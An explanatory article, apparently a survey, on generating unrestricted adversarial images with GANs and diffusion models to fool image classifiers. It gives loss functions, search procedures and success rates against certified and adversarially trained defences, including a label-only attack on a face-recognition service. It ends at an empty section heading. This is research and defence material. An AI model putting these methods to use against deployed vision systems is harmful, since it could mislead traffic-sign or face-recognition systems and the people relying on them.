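# Unrestricted adversarial images from generative models, and why diffusion models replaced GANs for making them

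## What is an unrestricted adversarial image, and how can a generative model make one?

An adversarial image is a picture that people put in one class and an image classifier puts in another. The best-known way to make one is to take a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, say of a stop sign, and change each colour value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People don't notice the change, but the classifier now labels the picture as some other sign. An attacker could also make a new stop sign, with a different font or at a smaller size, that drivers read correctly and the classifier mislabels. A picture of that sign doesn't have to be a slightly altered copy of an existing photograph. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) gave this hypothetical example in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* and called such pictures "unrestricted adversarial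 examples".

Finding such pictures by hand would be too slow, so attackers use generative models, which are neural networks that learn from a large set of images how to turn random numbers into new images. The early attacks used generative adversarial networks (GANs). Since 2023 most have used diffusion models, and *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists eighteen papers that use them to attack image classifiers. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) gives the usual reason for the switch: diffusion models outperform GANs at image generation. Even if they do, that may not be why the attacks work.

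### Two definitions

Song and colleagues state the difference in set notation. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be all digital images and $\mathcal{O} \subseteq \mathcal{I}$ the legitimate ones, meaning those that look realistic to people. An oracle $o$ assigns each image in $\mathcal{O}$ to one of $K$ classes; it stands for human judgment. The target classifier $f$ assigns every image in $\mathcal{I}$ to one of the same $K$ classes, pure static included. Let $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images, $\epsilon$ a small positive number, and $\|\cdot\|$ a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change. The perturbation-based adversarial images are then

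$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\}$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

Read from left to right, the chain of symbols in $\mathcal{A}_p$ means that the classifier labels the original image correctly, people see the same class in the altered image, and the classifier assigns the altered image a different class. The last condition, $o(x) \neq f(x)$, is the only one an image must meet to belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$, so every perturbation-based adversarial image is also an unrestricted one. The converse is false, because the new stop sign is in $\mathcal{A}_u$ but has no test image within $\epsilon$ of it.

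Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. In the altered photograph above, it is at most $\epsilon = 8/255$, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and $L_0$ counts how many values changed.

The definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ doesn't require an attacker, so any ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong is a member. A classifier with 95% accuracy gets one photograph in twenty wrong, so showing a few members proves little. An attack adds the ability to produce them on demand, in quantity, for a chosen class and against classifiers that resist the older methods.

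Nobody can write the oracle as a program, so finding $o(x)$ for a new picture requires asking people. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) also treat the oracle as a human observer in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, and they add two possible answers, "a natural image of something else" and "noise". They needed the first because they generated company-style logos that a traffic-sign detector mistook for signs. A person sees no sign of any class in such a logo, so the original two definitions don't cover it.

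### What the epsilon bound did for the attacker

The bound limits the attacker, but it also saves a lot of work. A test photograph comes with a label, and if the change is small enough, no one would label the altered picture differently, so the attacker can assume $o(x) = o(x')$ without asking anyone. Song and colleagues point out that earlier work relied on this assumption. It holds only while the bound is small, because a large enough change can mislead people as well as the classifier, in which case the attack has failed.

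With the label settled, the attack becomes an optimisation problem, and the standard way to solve it is projected gradient descent (PGD). Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write $\mathcal{S}$ for the set of allowed perturbations and $L$ for the classifier's loss, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct label $y$. Each step is

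$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \eta\, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so all values move by the same amount. The projection $\Pi$ then returns any value that has strayed outside the allowed region to its edge. Take $\epsilon = 8/255$ and a step of $2/255$: a pixel that moves the same way each time reaches the limit after four steps and stays there. A single step of size $\epsilon$ is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

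Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. So they trained networks on PGD images, a defence known as adversarial training. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack, and their network for handwritten digits kept more than 89%. The guarantee they sought covers only perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. It doesn't cover a newly generated image of a stop sign, because that image isn't a perturbation of an existing one, and this is why unrestricted images interested people who study defences.

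PGD needs the gradient, so it requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker can inspect the target network's parameters and compute with them. An attacker with black-box access can only submit images and see the network's outputs. Black-box attackers often attack a substitute network instead and rely on transferability, meaning that images made to fool one network may also fool another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any class other than the true class $y$, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular wrong class, called the attack class $y_a$.

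Without $\epsilon$, the attacker has no labelled photograph to stay close to, so the true class has to come from the generator. A class-conditional generator $g(z, y)$ takes random numbers $z$ and a requested class $y$. An ideal one would satisfy $o(g(z,y)) = y$ for every $z$, so the attacker would only need to find a $z$ with $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$ to get a picture in $\mathcal{A}_u$.

A real generator given the label 3 will sometimes draw an 8. If the target classifier then labels the image an 8, the classifier is right and the attack has produced a flipped-label image. The intended label $y$ is therefore only probably correct, which is why Song and colleagues paid people to label their images. Worse, that probability applies to randomly chosen values of $z$, while an attacker searches for values whose images the classifier doesn't label $y$. The generator's own mistakes are among the easiest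 such images to find.

### From scratch, or from a photograph

The word "unrestricted" now covers edited images as well as images made from scratch. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) criticize the literature for using the term imprecisely and propose a definition that admits only edits. Under this definition, an attacker transforms an image that the classifier labels correctly, with no pixel-norm limit on the change. People must still choose the original class, while the classifier must choose a different one. People must also rate the edited images about as free of visible tampering as the originals, with average ratings differing by no more than a set tolerance (0.2 in the study). Images made from scratch fall outside this definition because they have no original to compare with.

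Some attacks recolour things that could plausibly be any colour, such as a background wall, and leave skin and sky alone. Others alter textures or hair colour. Diffusion-based attacks usually convert the photograph into a generative model's internal representation, change that, and convert it back. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) uses "unrestricted" for subtle edits of this sort, while the LiDAR paper uses it only for new inputs. *ScoreAdv* (2025), another diffusion attack, has "natural adversarial examples" in its title.

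An edited photograph takes its label from the original, although that label is less reliable than it would be after a tiny perturbation. An image made from scratch has no original, so its label is correct only if the generator produced the requested class. A good result for a diffusion model on edits is therefore weak evidence that diffusion models still produce the requested class when an attacker interferes with generation.

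Using a GAN does not by itself make an attack unrestricted. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) trained a generator, AdvGAN, that takes a photograph $x$ and outputs only a perturbation $G(x)$, which is added to the photograph to make the adversarial image $x + G(x)$. One part of the training loss rewards errors by the target classifier, another rewards realism, and a third penalises any perturbation whose $L_2$ norm exceeds a chosen limit. In their experiments they also kept every change within an $L_\infty$ bound, which was 8 out of 255 on CIFAR-10. The resulting images are therefore perturbation-based, and the advantage of using a GAN is speed. Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 images in under a hundredth of a second, while the optimisation method they compared it with needed more than three hours.

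Xiao and colleagues also show how much a black-box attack depends on its substitute model. Against one CIFAR-10 classifier, AdvGAN succeeded 10.3% of the time when they trained the substitute once on ordinary images. The rate rose to 78.5% when they kept retraining the substitute on the classifier's predictions for AdvGAN's adversarial images.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019) use another label, "non-constrained", in *AT-GAN*. They retrain a GAN's generator so that, ideally, any random input yields an image the classifier gets wrong, with no search for a suitable $z$. To distinguish their method, they redefine "unrestricted" images as those made by slightly changing an existing generator's random input, and treat these as a subset of the non-constrained ones. Under Song's original definition, the non-constrained images are instead a subset of the unrestricted ones, because $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains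 every legitimate image on which people and the classifier disagree, however it was produced. Wang and colleagues' narrower definition describes Song's search procedure, which keeps $z$ near a random starting point. From here on, "unrestricted" has Song's broad meaning, and edited images are identified as edits.

### How a GAN makes an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the GAN as two networks that train against each other. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Training alternates between updates to $D$ that raise the following quantity and updates to $G$ that lower it:

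$$V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

If the generator reproduced the distribution of real images exactly, the best possible discriminator would output $1/2$ for every picture. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that this exact match is the unique optimum, but their proof assumes networks with unlimited capacity. In practice, the training of the two networks must be synchronized, because a generator that trains too long without updates to the discriminator can collapse and map many latent vectors to the same picture.

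After training, only the generator is needed, and one pass through it produces a finished image. A class-conditional GAN takes the requested class $y$ as a second input. The generator is differentiable, so an attacker can backpropagate the classifier's loss through it to $z$, just as PGD backpropagates the loss to the pixels. But once $y$ is fixed, the attacker can adjust only $z$, and a change to $z$ can alter the whole image.

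### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model reaches its image in many small steps. The version most later work builds on is the DDPM, which Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, named after their title. It has a forward process with nothing to learn: take a training image $x_0$, shrink its values slightly, add a little Gaussian noise, and repeat $T = 1{,}000$ times. The noise added at step $t$ has variance $\beta_t$, which rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. Write $\alpha_t = 1 - \beta_t$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ for the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. Then one can jump straight to any step:

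$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; n, \qquad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

With these settings, the weight on the original image is about 0.28 at step 500 and below 0.01 at step 1,000, when the picture is effectively noise.

The learned part is a network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$ that takes a noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise $n$ in the image. (This standard notation is unrelated to the pixel bound $\epsilon$.) Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared error $\|n - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$ on randomly chosen images, steps and noise samples, without having to balance it against an opposing network as in a GAN.

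Generation runs the other way. The reverse process starts from pure noise $x_T$ and repeats

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1 - \alpha_t}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}\, \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t n.$$

Each step subtracts a small part of the predicted noise, rescales the result, and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise $n$ with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Because the network runs again at every step on whatever $x_t$ it receives, an attacker can alter the half-finished image and the remaining steps will keep denoising it, which a one-pass generator doesn't allow. For instance, the attacker can add a term that raises the probability the target classifier gives to the attack class (adversarial guidance).

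The price is time. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, report that a DDPM needs about 20 hours to produce 50,000 images of 32 by 32 pixels on a GPU that gets the same number from a GAN in less than a minute. Their remedy, the DDIM sampler, uses the same trained network and drops the fresh noise. It first estimates the finished image,

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

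and then steps to

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t).$$

The sampler can skip most of the 1,000 steps, which makes it 10 to 50 times faster at comparable quality. It is also deterministic, so the starting noise $x_T$ fixes the final image, much as $z$ does in a GAN. But $x_T$ has as many numbers as the image, while a GAN's latent vector usually has a few hundred at most. DDIM inversion runs the procedure backwards, from a photograph to a noise pattern that regenerates it. Attacks that edit photographs often begin with this step.

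Another way to save computation, used by most large text-to-image systems, is to run diffusion on a compressed version of the image. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first train an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses an image to a smaller grid of numbers and a decoder that restores it. With a compression factor of 8, a picture 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. The diffusion model does all its noising and denoising on this grid, and one pass through the decoder turns the result into pixels. A text prompt steers the denoising through cross-attention layers, which feed information from the words into each part of the grid. Stable Diffusion works this way. The "latent" here is a spatial grid that the model refines step by step, unlike a GAN's latent vector. Diffusion models and GANs aren't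 fully separate, though, because Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder partly against a GAN-style discriminator.

### The numbers that papers report

Several of the usual measures evaluate a whole set of generated images. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017), passes generated and real images through the Inception network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes the distance between the two Gaussians. A lower FID is better, but the score depends on which real images are used. The CIFAR-10 model of Ho and colleagues scores 3.17 against the training set and 5.24 against the test set. The Inception Score uses no real images. It rises when the Inception network classifies each generated image confidently and the set covers many classes. Precision is the share of generated images whose features fall in the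 region occupied by real images, and recall is the share of real images whose features fall in the region occupied by generated images.

LPIPS and SSIM measure how similar two images are. LPIPS is a distance between the images' features in a trained network, so a lower score means they are more alike. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure patch by patch, and a higher score means more similarity. *SDXL* (2023), for example, uses both to check how faithfully an autoencoder reconstructs photographs. Both measures suit edited images, which can be compared with their originals. An image made from scratch has no original, so someone first has to choose a reference, such as the picture the generator would have produced without the attack.

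Attack success rate is the share of generated images that the target classifier gets wrong. Papers usually check the classifier's answer against the class requested from the generator rather than a human label, which can change the rate substantially. Suppose a generator draws the wrong class in 1% of images and the classifier misclassifies 1% of images. Out of 10,000 images generated with no attack, about 100 show the wrong class (flipped-label images). The classifier labels nearly all of these correctly, so its answers don't match the requested class and are counted as errors. It also misclassifies about 99 of the other 9,900. The measured success rate is about 2%, and about half of it comes from flipped-label images.

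## How did the GAN attacks work, and what did they achieve?

In one of the earliest GAN attacks, *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) started from an existing picture, such as a handwritten 5, and looked for the most similar picture that a classifier labels differently. Searching over pixel values tends to produce a 5 covered in speckle. They searched over a GAN's latent vectors instead, expecting any picture from the generator to look like handwriting.

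A generator only runs from latent vector to image, so the attack needs a way back. After training a generator $G$ on unlabelled images, Zhao and colleagues trained a second network, the inverter $I$, which takes an image and outputs a latent vector. Its training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x \|G(I(x)) - x\| + \mathbb{E}_z \|z - I(G(z))\|.$$

The left-hand term penalises images that change on the trip to a latent vector and back. The right-hand term does the same for latent vectors, which keeps the inverter's outputs in the range that the generator met in training. The attack then looks for

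$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$$

and returns the image $G(z^*)$.

The search moves outward from $I(x)$ in thin shells. It draws 5,000 random vectors at distances between 0 and 0.01 from $I(x)$, turns each into an image, and runs the classifier on it. If every label equals $f(x)$, the search moves on to the shell between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on. It stops at the first shell with a changed label and keeps the closest vector whose label changed. Against LeNet, an early neural network for reading digits, the nearest changed label was 1.61 away on average, so a single picture would take about 160 shells and 800,000 generated images. A faster version starts with one wide ball and repeatedly shrinks it towards the nearest success, which cut the time to about a quarter. Both versions need only the classifier's labels, so they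 also work on a random forest, which classifies by a vote among decision trees and has no gradient to follow.

Zhao and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a dataset of small handwritten digits, against a random forest with 90% accuracy and LeNet with 99%. Fooling LeNet took larger changes (a distance of 1.61, against 1.24 for the random forest), and across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally needed larger changes. They proposed using this distance to compare classifiers without labelled data. But larger changes also made more of the images unconvincing. In a small pilot study, 88% of the answers about images made against the random forest said they looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet.

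The condition $f(G(\tilde z)) \neq f(x)$ depends only on the classifier's outputs, not on human judgment. Even if a classifier labeled every possible image as people do, the search would still end, at the nearest picture that really shows a different digit. The more accurate the classifier, the closer the attack comes to this case, and Zhao and colleagues concede that large changes sometimes produced images of another class. They also attacked a classifier that separates photographs of churches from photographs of towers with only 71% accuracy. To turn a "church" into a "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. A person might well call the result a tower too. In the pilot study on digits, people judged whether the images looked handwritten and which one was closer to the original, but they weren't asked which digit they saw.

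### A gradient search from a random start

Song and colleagues dropped both the photograph and the inverter. Their attack starts from a random latent vector and a requested class $y$, and it follows the target classifier's gradient, so it needs white-box access. Their generator comes from an auxiliary classifier GAN (AC-GAN), in which an auxiliary classifier $c$ learns to predict the class of real and generated images. Training rewards the generator when $c$ assigns its image to the requested class.

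The attacker samples a latent vector $z^0$ from a normal distribution, picks an attack class $y_a$, and adjusts $z$ to minimise $\mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f(y_a \mid g(z,y)),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \operatorname{mean}_i\, \max\big(0,\ |z_i - z^0_i| - \epsilon\big),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c(y \mid g(z,y)).$$

Here $f(y_a \mid x)$ is the probability the target classifier gives the attack class, and the mean in $\mathcal{L}_1$ is over the coordinates of the latent vector. The margin $\epsilon$ applies in latent space and is not a bound on pixels.

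$\mathcal{L}_0$ falls as the target classifier gives more probability to the attack class. $\mathcal{L}_1$ is zero while every coordinate of $z$ stays within $\epsilon$ of its starting value. Without this term, the search might end at the same picture every time. Staying close to $z^0$ should also help to preserve the class, because a randomly chosen latent vector usually produces an image of the requested class. The limit is soft. With $\lambda_1 = 100$, moving every coordinate 0.01 past the margin adds 1 to the loss, which is outweighed if the move multiplies the probability of the attack class by more than about 2.7. $\mathcal{L}_2$ falls as the auxiliary classifier becomes more confident that the image shows $y$. Song and colleagues hoped that $c$ and $f$ would make largely unrelated mistakes, so that an image could fool $f$ while $c$ still labelled it correctly.

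The search loop sets $z = z^0$, takes between 100 and 500 gradient steps depending on the experiment, and then checks the classifier's prediction. If $f$ predicts the attack class, the attacker keeps the image. Otherwise, the loop draws a new $z^0$ and starts again. For an untargeted attack, $\mathcal{L}_0$ rewards a higher probability for the most likely wrong class.

Only $\mathcal{L}_2$ checks whether the image still shows the requested class, and Song and colleagues removed it from every MNIST run by setting $\lambda_2 = 0$. In those runs, which include their best-known results, only the generator's training and the pull back towards $z^0$ preserved the digit. They used the term for their other two datasets, house numbers (SVHN) and celebrity faces (CelebA), with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 100$. They also use a proposition about random linear functions to argue that the classifier is more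 likely to make a mistake than the generator.

A variant of the attack adds noise to the finished image:

$$g(z,y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

The search adjusts $z$ together with $\tau$, which has one number for every pixel value. The tanh function stays between −1 and 1, so the noise changes no pixel value by more than $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. This variant would reduce to something close to PGD if the "generator" returned stored test images and $\lambda_1$ were so large that $z$ couldn't change, because the search could then adjust only the noise.

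### What the crowd workers saw

Song and colleagues hired their labellers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Five workers assigned each image a class or marked it as belonging to none, and the majority vote counted as the true label. The vote matched the official label on 99.6% of ordinary MNIST digits. The generated images were harder to read, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

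The main targets were two certified defences, which are networks with a mathematically proven limit on the damage small perturbations can do. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) trained one for MNIST in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*. They proved that changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot push its test error above 35%. The other network, by Eric Wong and Zico Kolter, had a limit of 5.8% for changes of the same size.

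Song and colleagues generated 1,000 untargeted images per digit against each network, without pixel noise. Workers saw the requested digit in 86.6% of the images made against Raghunathan's network and 88.8% of those made against Wong and Kolter's. Song and colleagues call these figures success rates and compare them with the certified limits of 35% and 5.8%, but the denominators differ. A certified limit is a share of all the images in a dataset. The success rates are shares of images that had already fooled the classifier, so they measure how often the requested digit survived the attack and leave out every failed search. They also varied a lot between digits. Workers recognised more than 96% of the images meant to be 8s, but only 48.3% and 57.3% of those meant to be 1s. About half of the apparent successes on 1s were therefore flipped-label images or images of no clear digit.

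An attacker could also beat a certified network by making the perturbation larger. Song and colleagues tried this with PGD, raising the bound to 0.31 for one network and 0.2 for the other, which made PGD succeed about as often as their own attack. They then showed workers an adversarial image next to a real one and asked which was artificial. For Raghunathan's network, workers picked out the PGD image 92.9% of the time and the GAN image 76.8% of the time. For Wong and Kolter's, the figures were 87.6% and 78.2%. The GAN images were therefore more convincing than the heavily perturbed digits, but workers still spotted about three in four, compared with the half they would have spotted by guessing.

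Networks defended by adversarial training did no better. Song and colleagues made 100 images for each pair of requested class and attack class, and had workers label them.

| Target classifier | PGD success | GAN attack | GAN attack with pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry's network, digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| ResNet, house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| ResNet, gender of faces | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

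They warn against comparing the PGD column directly with the others, since the PGD attacks were untargeted and limited to small changes. PGD's rates are also percentages of test images, while the GAN attack's rates cover only images that had already fooled the classifier. The PGD column mainly shows that two of the three networks resisted the kind of attack they had been trained on.

Song and colleagues tested transfer by giving other MNIST classifiers the images that were made against Mądry's network and confirmed by workers. Most images from the basic attack failed to transfer. An ordinary ResNet labelled 92.7% of them correctly, and the most vulnerable network, Raghunathan's, labelled 77.1% correctly. Adding pixel noise to the attack lowered the ResNet's accuracy to 73.8%. Wong and Kolter's network, which labelled 98.2% of ordinary digits correctly, fell to 63.0%. For most of the classifiers,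 much of the transfer therefore came from the noise, which is a perturbation of the older kind. At up to 0.3 per pixel, the noise was also nearly as large as the 0.31 perturbation that made the PGD digits so easy to spot.

### Why the certificates still held

For most test images $x$, a certificate of this kind proves that $f(x') = o(x)$ for every $x'$ that differs from $x$ by at most 0.1 in each pixel. A newly generated digit is almost never that close to a certified test image, so misclassifying it doesn't contradict the certificate. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) checked this for a related attack in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*. They picked ten generated digits that looked much like the training data and found that the $L_\infty$ distance to the nearest training image was about 0.84, more than eight times the certified radius.

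Running the proof again on the generated digit wouldn't help the defender, because it could show at most that the classifier gives the same answer for every image very close to that digit. If the classifier misreads the digit, a successful proof would only show that it misreads those images too. Song and colleagues write that they had not broken the defences, because their attack belongs to a different threat model. Their images do show, however, that a certified network can't be trusted to read every clearly written digit.

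### Retraining the generator

Song's search has to run separately for every image. Wang and colleagues put the work into training instead. They trained an ordinary class-conditional generator $G_0$, copied it, and went on training the copy $G_a$ to minimise $\alpha \mathcal{L}_a + \beta \mathcal{L}_d$, where

$$\mathcal{L}_a = \mathbb{E}_z\left[H\big(f(G_a(z,y)),\, y_a\big)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_d = \mathbb{E}_z\left[\|G_0(z,y) + \rho - G_a(z,y)\|_2\right].$$

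$H$ is the cross-entropy, which falls as the classifier's prediction moves towards the attack class, so $\mathcal{L}_a$ is lower for images that fool the classifier. $\mathcal{L}_d$ penalises differences between the copy's image and the one the original would have generated from the same latent vector, apart from a little random noise $\rho$.

Not counting training time, the AT-GAN generator made 1,000 MNIST images in 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for PGD and at least two and a half minutes for Song's search. Wang and colleagues also reported that AT-GAN succeeded 90.0% to 99.7% of the time against four MNIST networks trained on PGD images, compared with 44.5% to 87.8% for Song's search. Unlike Song's own figures, these rates include failed searches, but they compare the classifier's answer with the requested class without using human labels. AT-GAN didn't always do better when its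 images were tested on other networks. When Wang and colleagues tested face images made against one network on a different, PGD-trained network, AT-GAN's images fooled it 17.6% of the time and Song's 38.8%.

Wang and colleagues argue that AT-GAN's images are realistic by proving that its output distribution approaches the original generator's as $\mathcal{L}_d$ shrinks to zero. In that limit, though, each image is an ordinary generated image plus a tiny change, and they note that a very large $\beta$ makes the method resemble a perturbation-based attack. With the weights they used on digits, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the images could differ more from the originals, and the theorem then does little to guarantee that they keep their class. Dunn and colleagues criticise AT-GAN for assuming that every image keeps its label, which they consider unlikely.

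Dunn and colleagues also retrained a generator, but they kept the discriminator to enforce realism and dropped the penalty for departing from the generator's original output. When they trained a GAN from scratch to produce images that were both realistic and adversarial, the two goals conflicted, with the gradients of their losses eventually pointing in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a fully trained GAN reduced the conflict but didn't remove it. When they applied the attack loss at every step, almost all the images soon fooled the classifier but looked unrealistic, so they applied it at only a fraction of the steps.

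They also hired crowd workers, who saw the requested digit in 80% of the images that had fooled Wong and Kolter's certified network and 90% of those that had fooled an undefended network. As a baseline, they generated digits with the same GAN before retraining it and kept the few that the certified network classified as a digit other than the one requested. Workers saw the requested digit in only 66% of these. The other third were largely the generator's mistakes rather than the classifier's. The rate therefore depends on the classifier as well as the generator, because the generator's mistakes make up a larger share of the apparent successes when the classifier seldom errs. This effect could help explain why Zhao's images looked worse against LeNet than against the random forest.

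Retraining the generator also made the attack harder to defend against. Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on images from Song's attack, and it learned to resist them within 300 training steps. Song's generator never changes, so the attack has little left to find once a classifier handles the region that the search explores. The same defence failed against their own attack. They retrained the generator from its original state after each round of classifier training, and after 30 rounds it still learned to fool the classifier with most of its images.

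### Finer control with StyleGAN

Meanwhile, GANs had improved. StyleGAN, which NVIDIA researchers introduced in 2018, could generate convincing faces at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. A small network turns the random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector, which gives each layer of the generator its own style variables. Early layers control coarse features. In a picture of a bedroom, for example, they control the camera's viewpoint, while middle layers control the furniture and late layers control colours and materials. Every layer also receives random noise, which affects only fine detail.

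Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, attacked through these inputs and left $z$ alone. Write $s$ for the style variables, $u$ for the noise and $J$ for the classifier's loss. To make an untargeted image, they found the class $\ell$ that the classifier considered least likely and repeated the step

$$s \leftarrow s - a\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_s J\big(f(g(s,u)),\, \ell\big),$$

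with a step size $a$ of 0.004, or a matching step for $u$. This is PGD's sign step without the projection. Two to ten steps were usually enough. Changes to the noise were barely visible, while changes to the style could recolour a scene, shift its viewpoint, or add and remove objects. An attacker could also restrict the changes to chosen layers.

This attack did much better in human evaluations than the earlier ones. Workers labelled 4,800 adversarial images from LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and objects, and their majority vote matched the true class 99.2% of the time (99.7% for noise changes and 98.7% for style changes). In a separate test, they mistook 74.7% of StyleGAN's ordinary images for real photographs, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based adversarial images and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The attack therefore reduced realism only slightly, at least over so few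 steps.

The choice of task may have helped, because a StyleGAN trained only on bedrooms has learned no other scene class, so even a large change of style probably still produces a bedroom. Faces are harder because one generator produces both men and women, and the classifier has to tell them apart. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that the attack sometimes removed men's beards or made women's faces more masculine, which moves the image towards the class the attack was meant to make the classifier predict. The labelling study covered only LSUN, not faces.

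They also tried their images on a classifier with randomised smoothing, a certified defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Its accuracy fell from 63.1% on ordinary images to 37.8% on noise-based adversarial images and 21.7% on style-based ones. Poursaeed and colleagues describe this as breaking the defence, but the certificate covers only changes with a small $L_2$ norm, and they say their adversarial images lie far from the originals in such norms. As with the MNIST certificates, the proof is still valid but doesn't cover these images.

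Adversarial training did work against these images. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (2021), by Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, a scene classifier that had misclassified all of the attack's images was trained on such images and then reached 78.4% accuracy on new ones. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs rose slightly, from 88.9% to 89.5%. Training on images from Song's attack also raised a digit classifier's accuracy on such images from 12.8% to 84.5%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary digits by 1.3 percentage points. Poursaeed and colleagues take the difference as evidence that Song's images are further from real ones.

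### An attack that sees only the label

The attacks on StyleGAN's inputs needed the classifier's gradient, which a commercial service doesn't reveal. Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, managed with only the top label. Their goal was a picture of one person that a face-recognition system names as another. An encoder turns a photograph of each person into latent variables for StyleGAN2, the successor to StyleGAN, with 18 vectors of 512 numbers per face. Call them $w_{\text{src}}$ for the person the picture should show and $w_{\text{trg}}$ for the person the system should report. The attack solves

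$$\min_{w}\ \|w - w_{\text{src}}\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(w)) = y_a,$$

where $y_a$ is the identity of the second person.

The search starts at $w_{\text{trg}}$, where the system gives the desired answer because the image really shows that person. It then moves towards $w_{\text{src}}$ while the answer stays the same. At the boundary between the two answers, it chooses a direction by estimating the gradient from the system's labels for random nearby points, then uses a binary search to return to the boundary. Na and colleagues took this procedure, HopSkipJump, from pixel space and applied it in StyleGAN2's latent space.

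The success rate is always 100%, because even the starting image counts as a success. Na and colleagues therefore measured how closely the result resembled the first person, using a face-similarity score (higher is better). On a system that could recognise 307 celebrities, their attack scored 0.665 after 500 queries, against 0.538 for HopSkipJump on pixels. By 10,000 queries the pixel attack had caught up, and at 20,000 it led by 0.895 to 0.819. The comparison slightly favoured the GAN attack, because Na and colleagues scored its images against StyleGAN2's reconstruction of the source photograph, not the photograph itself.

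With permission from the company Clarifai, they also attacked its celebrity recognition service, which could recognize more than 10,000 people. Each image took about 20,000 queries, or roughly $20 at the quoted price of a tenth of a cent per query. The average similarity over five pairs of celebrities was lower, at 0.694. They did not have people judge who the finished images showed, and they observed that an image was sometimes unusable even when its latent variables were very close to the source's. This matters because their search uses closeness in latent space as a proxy for visual similarity.

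### Narrow data and a single pass

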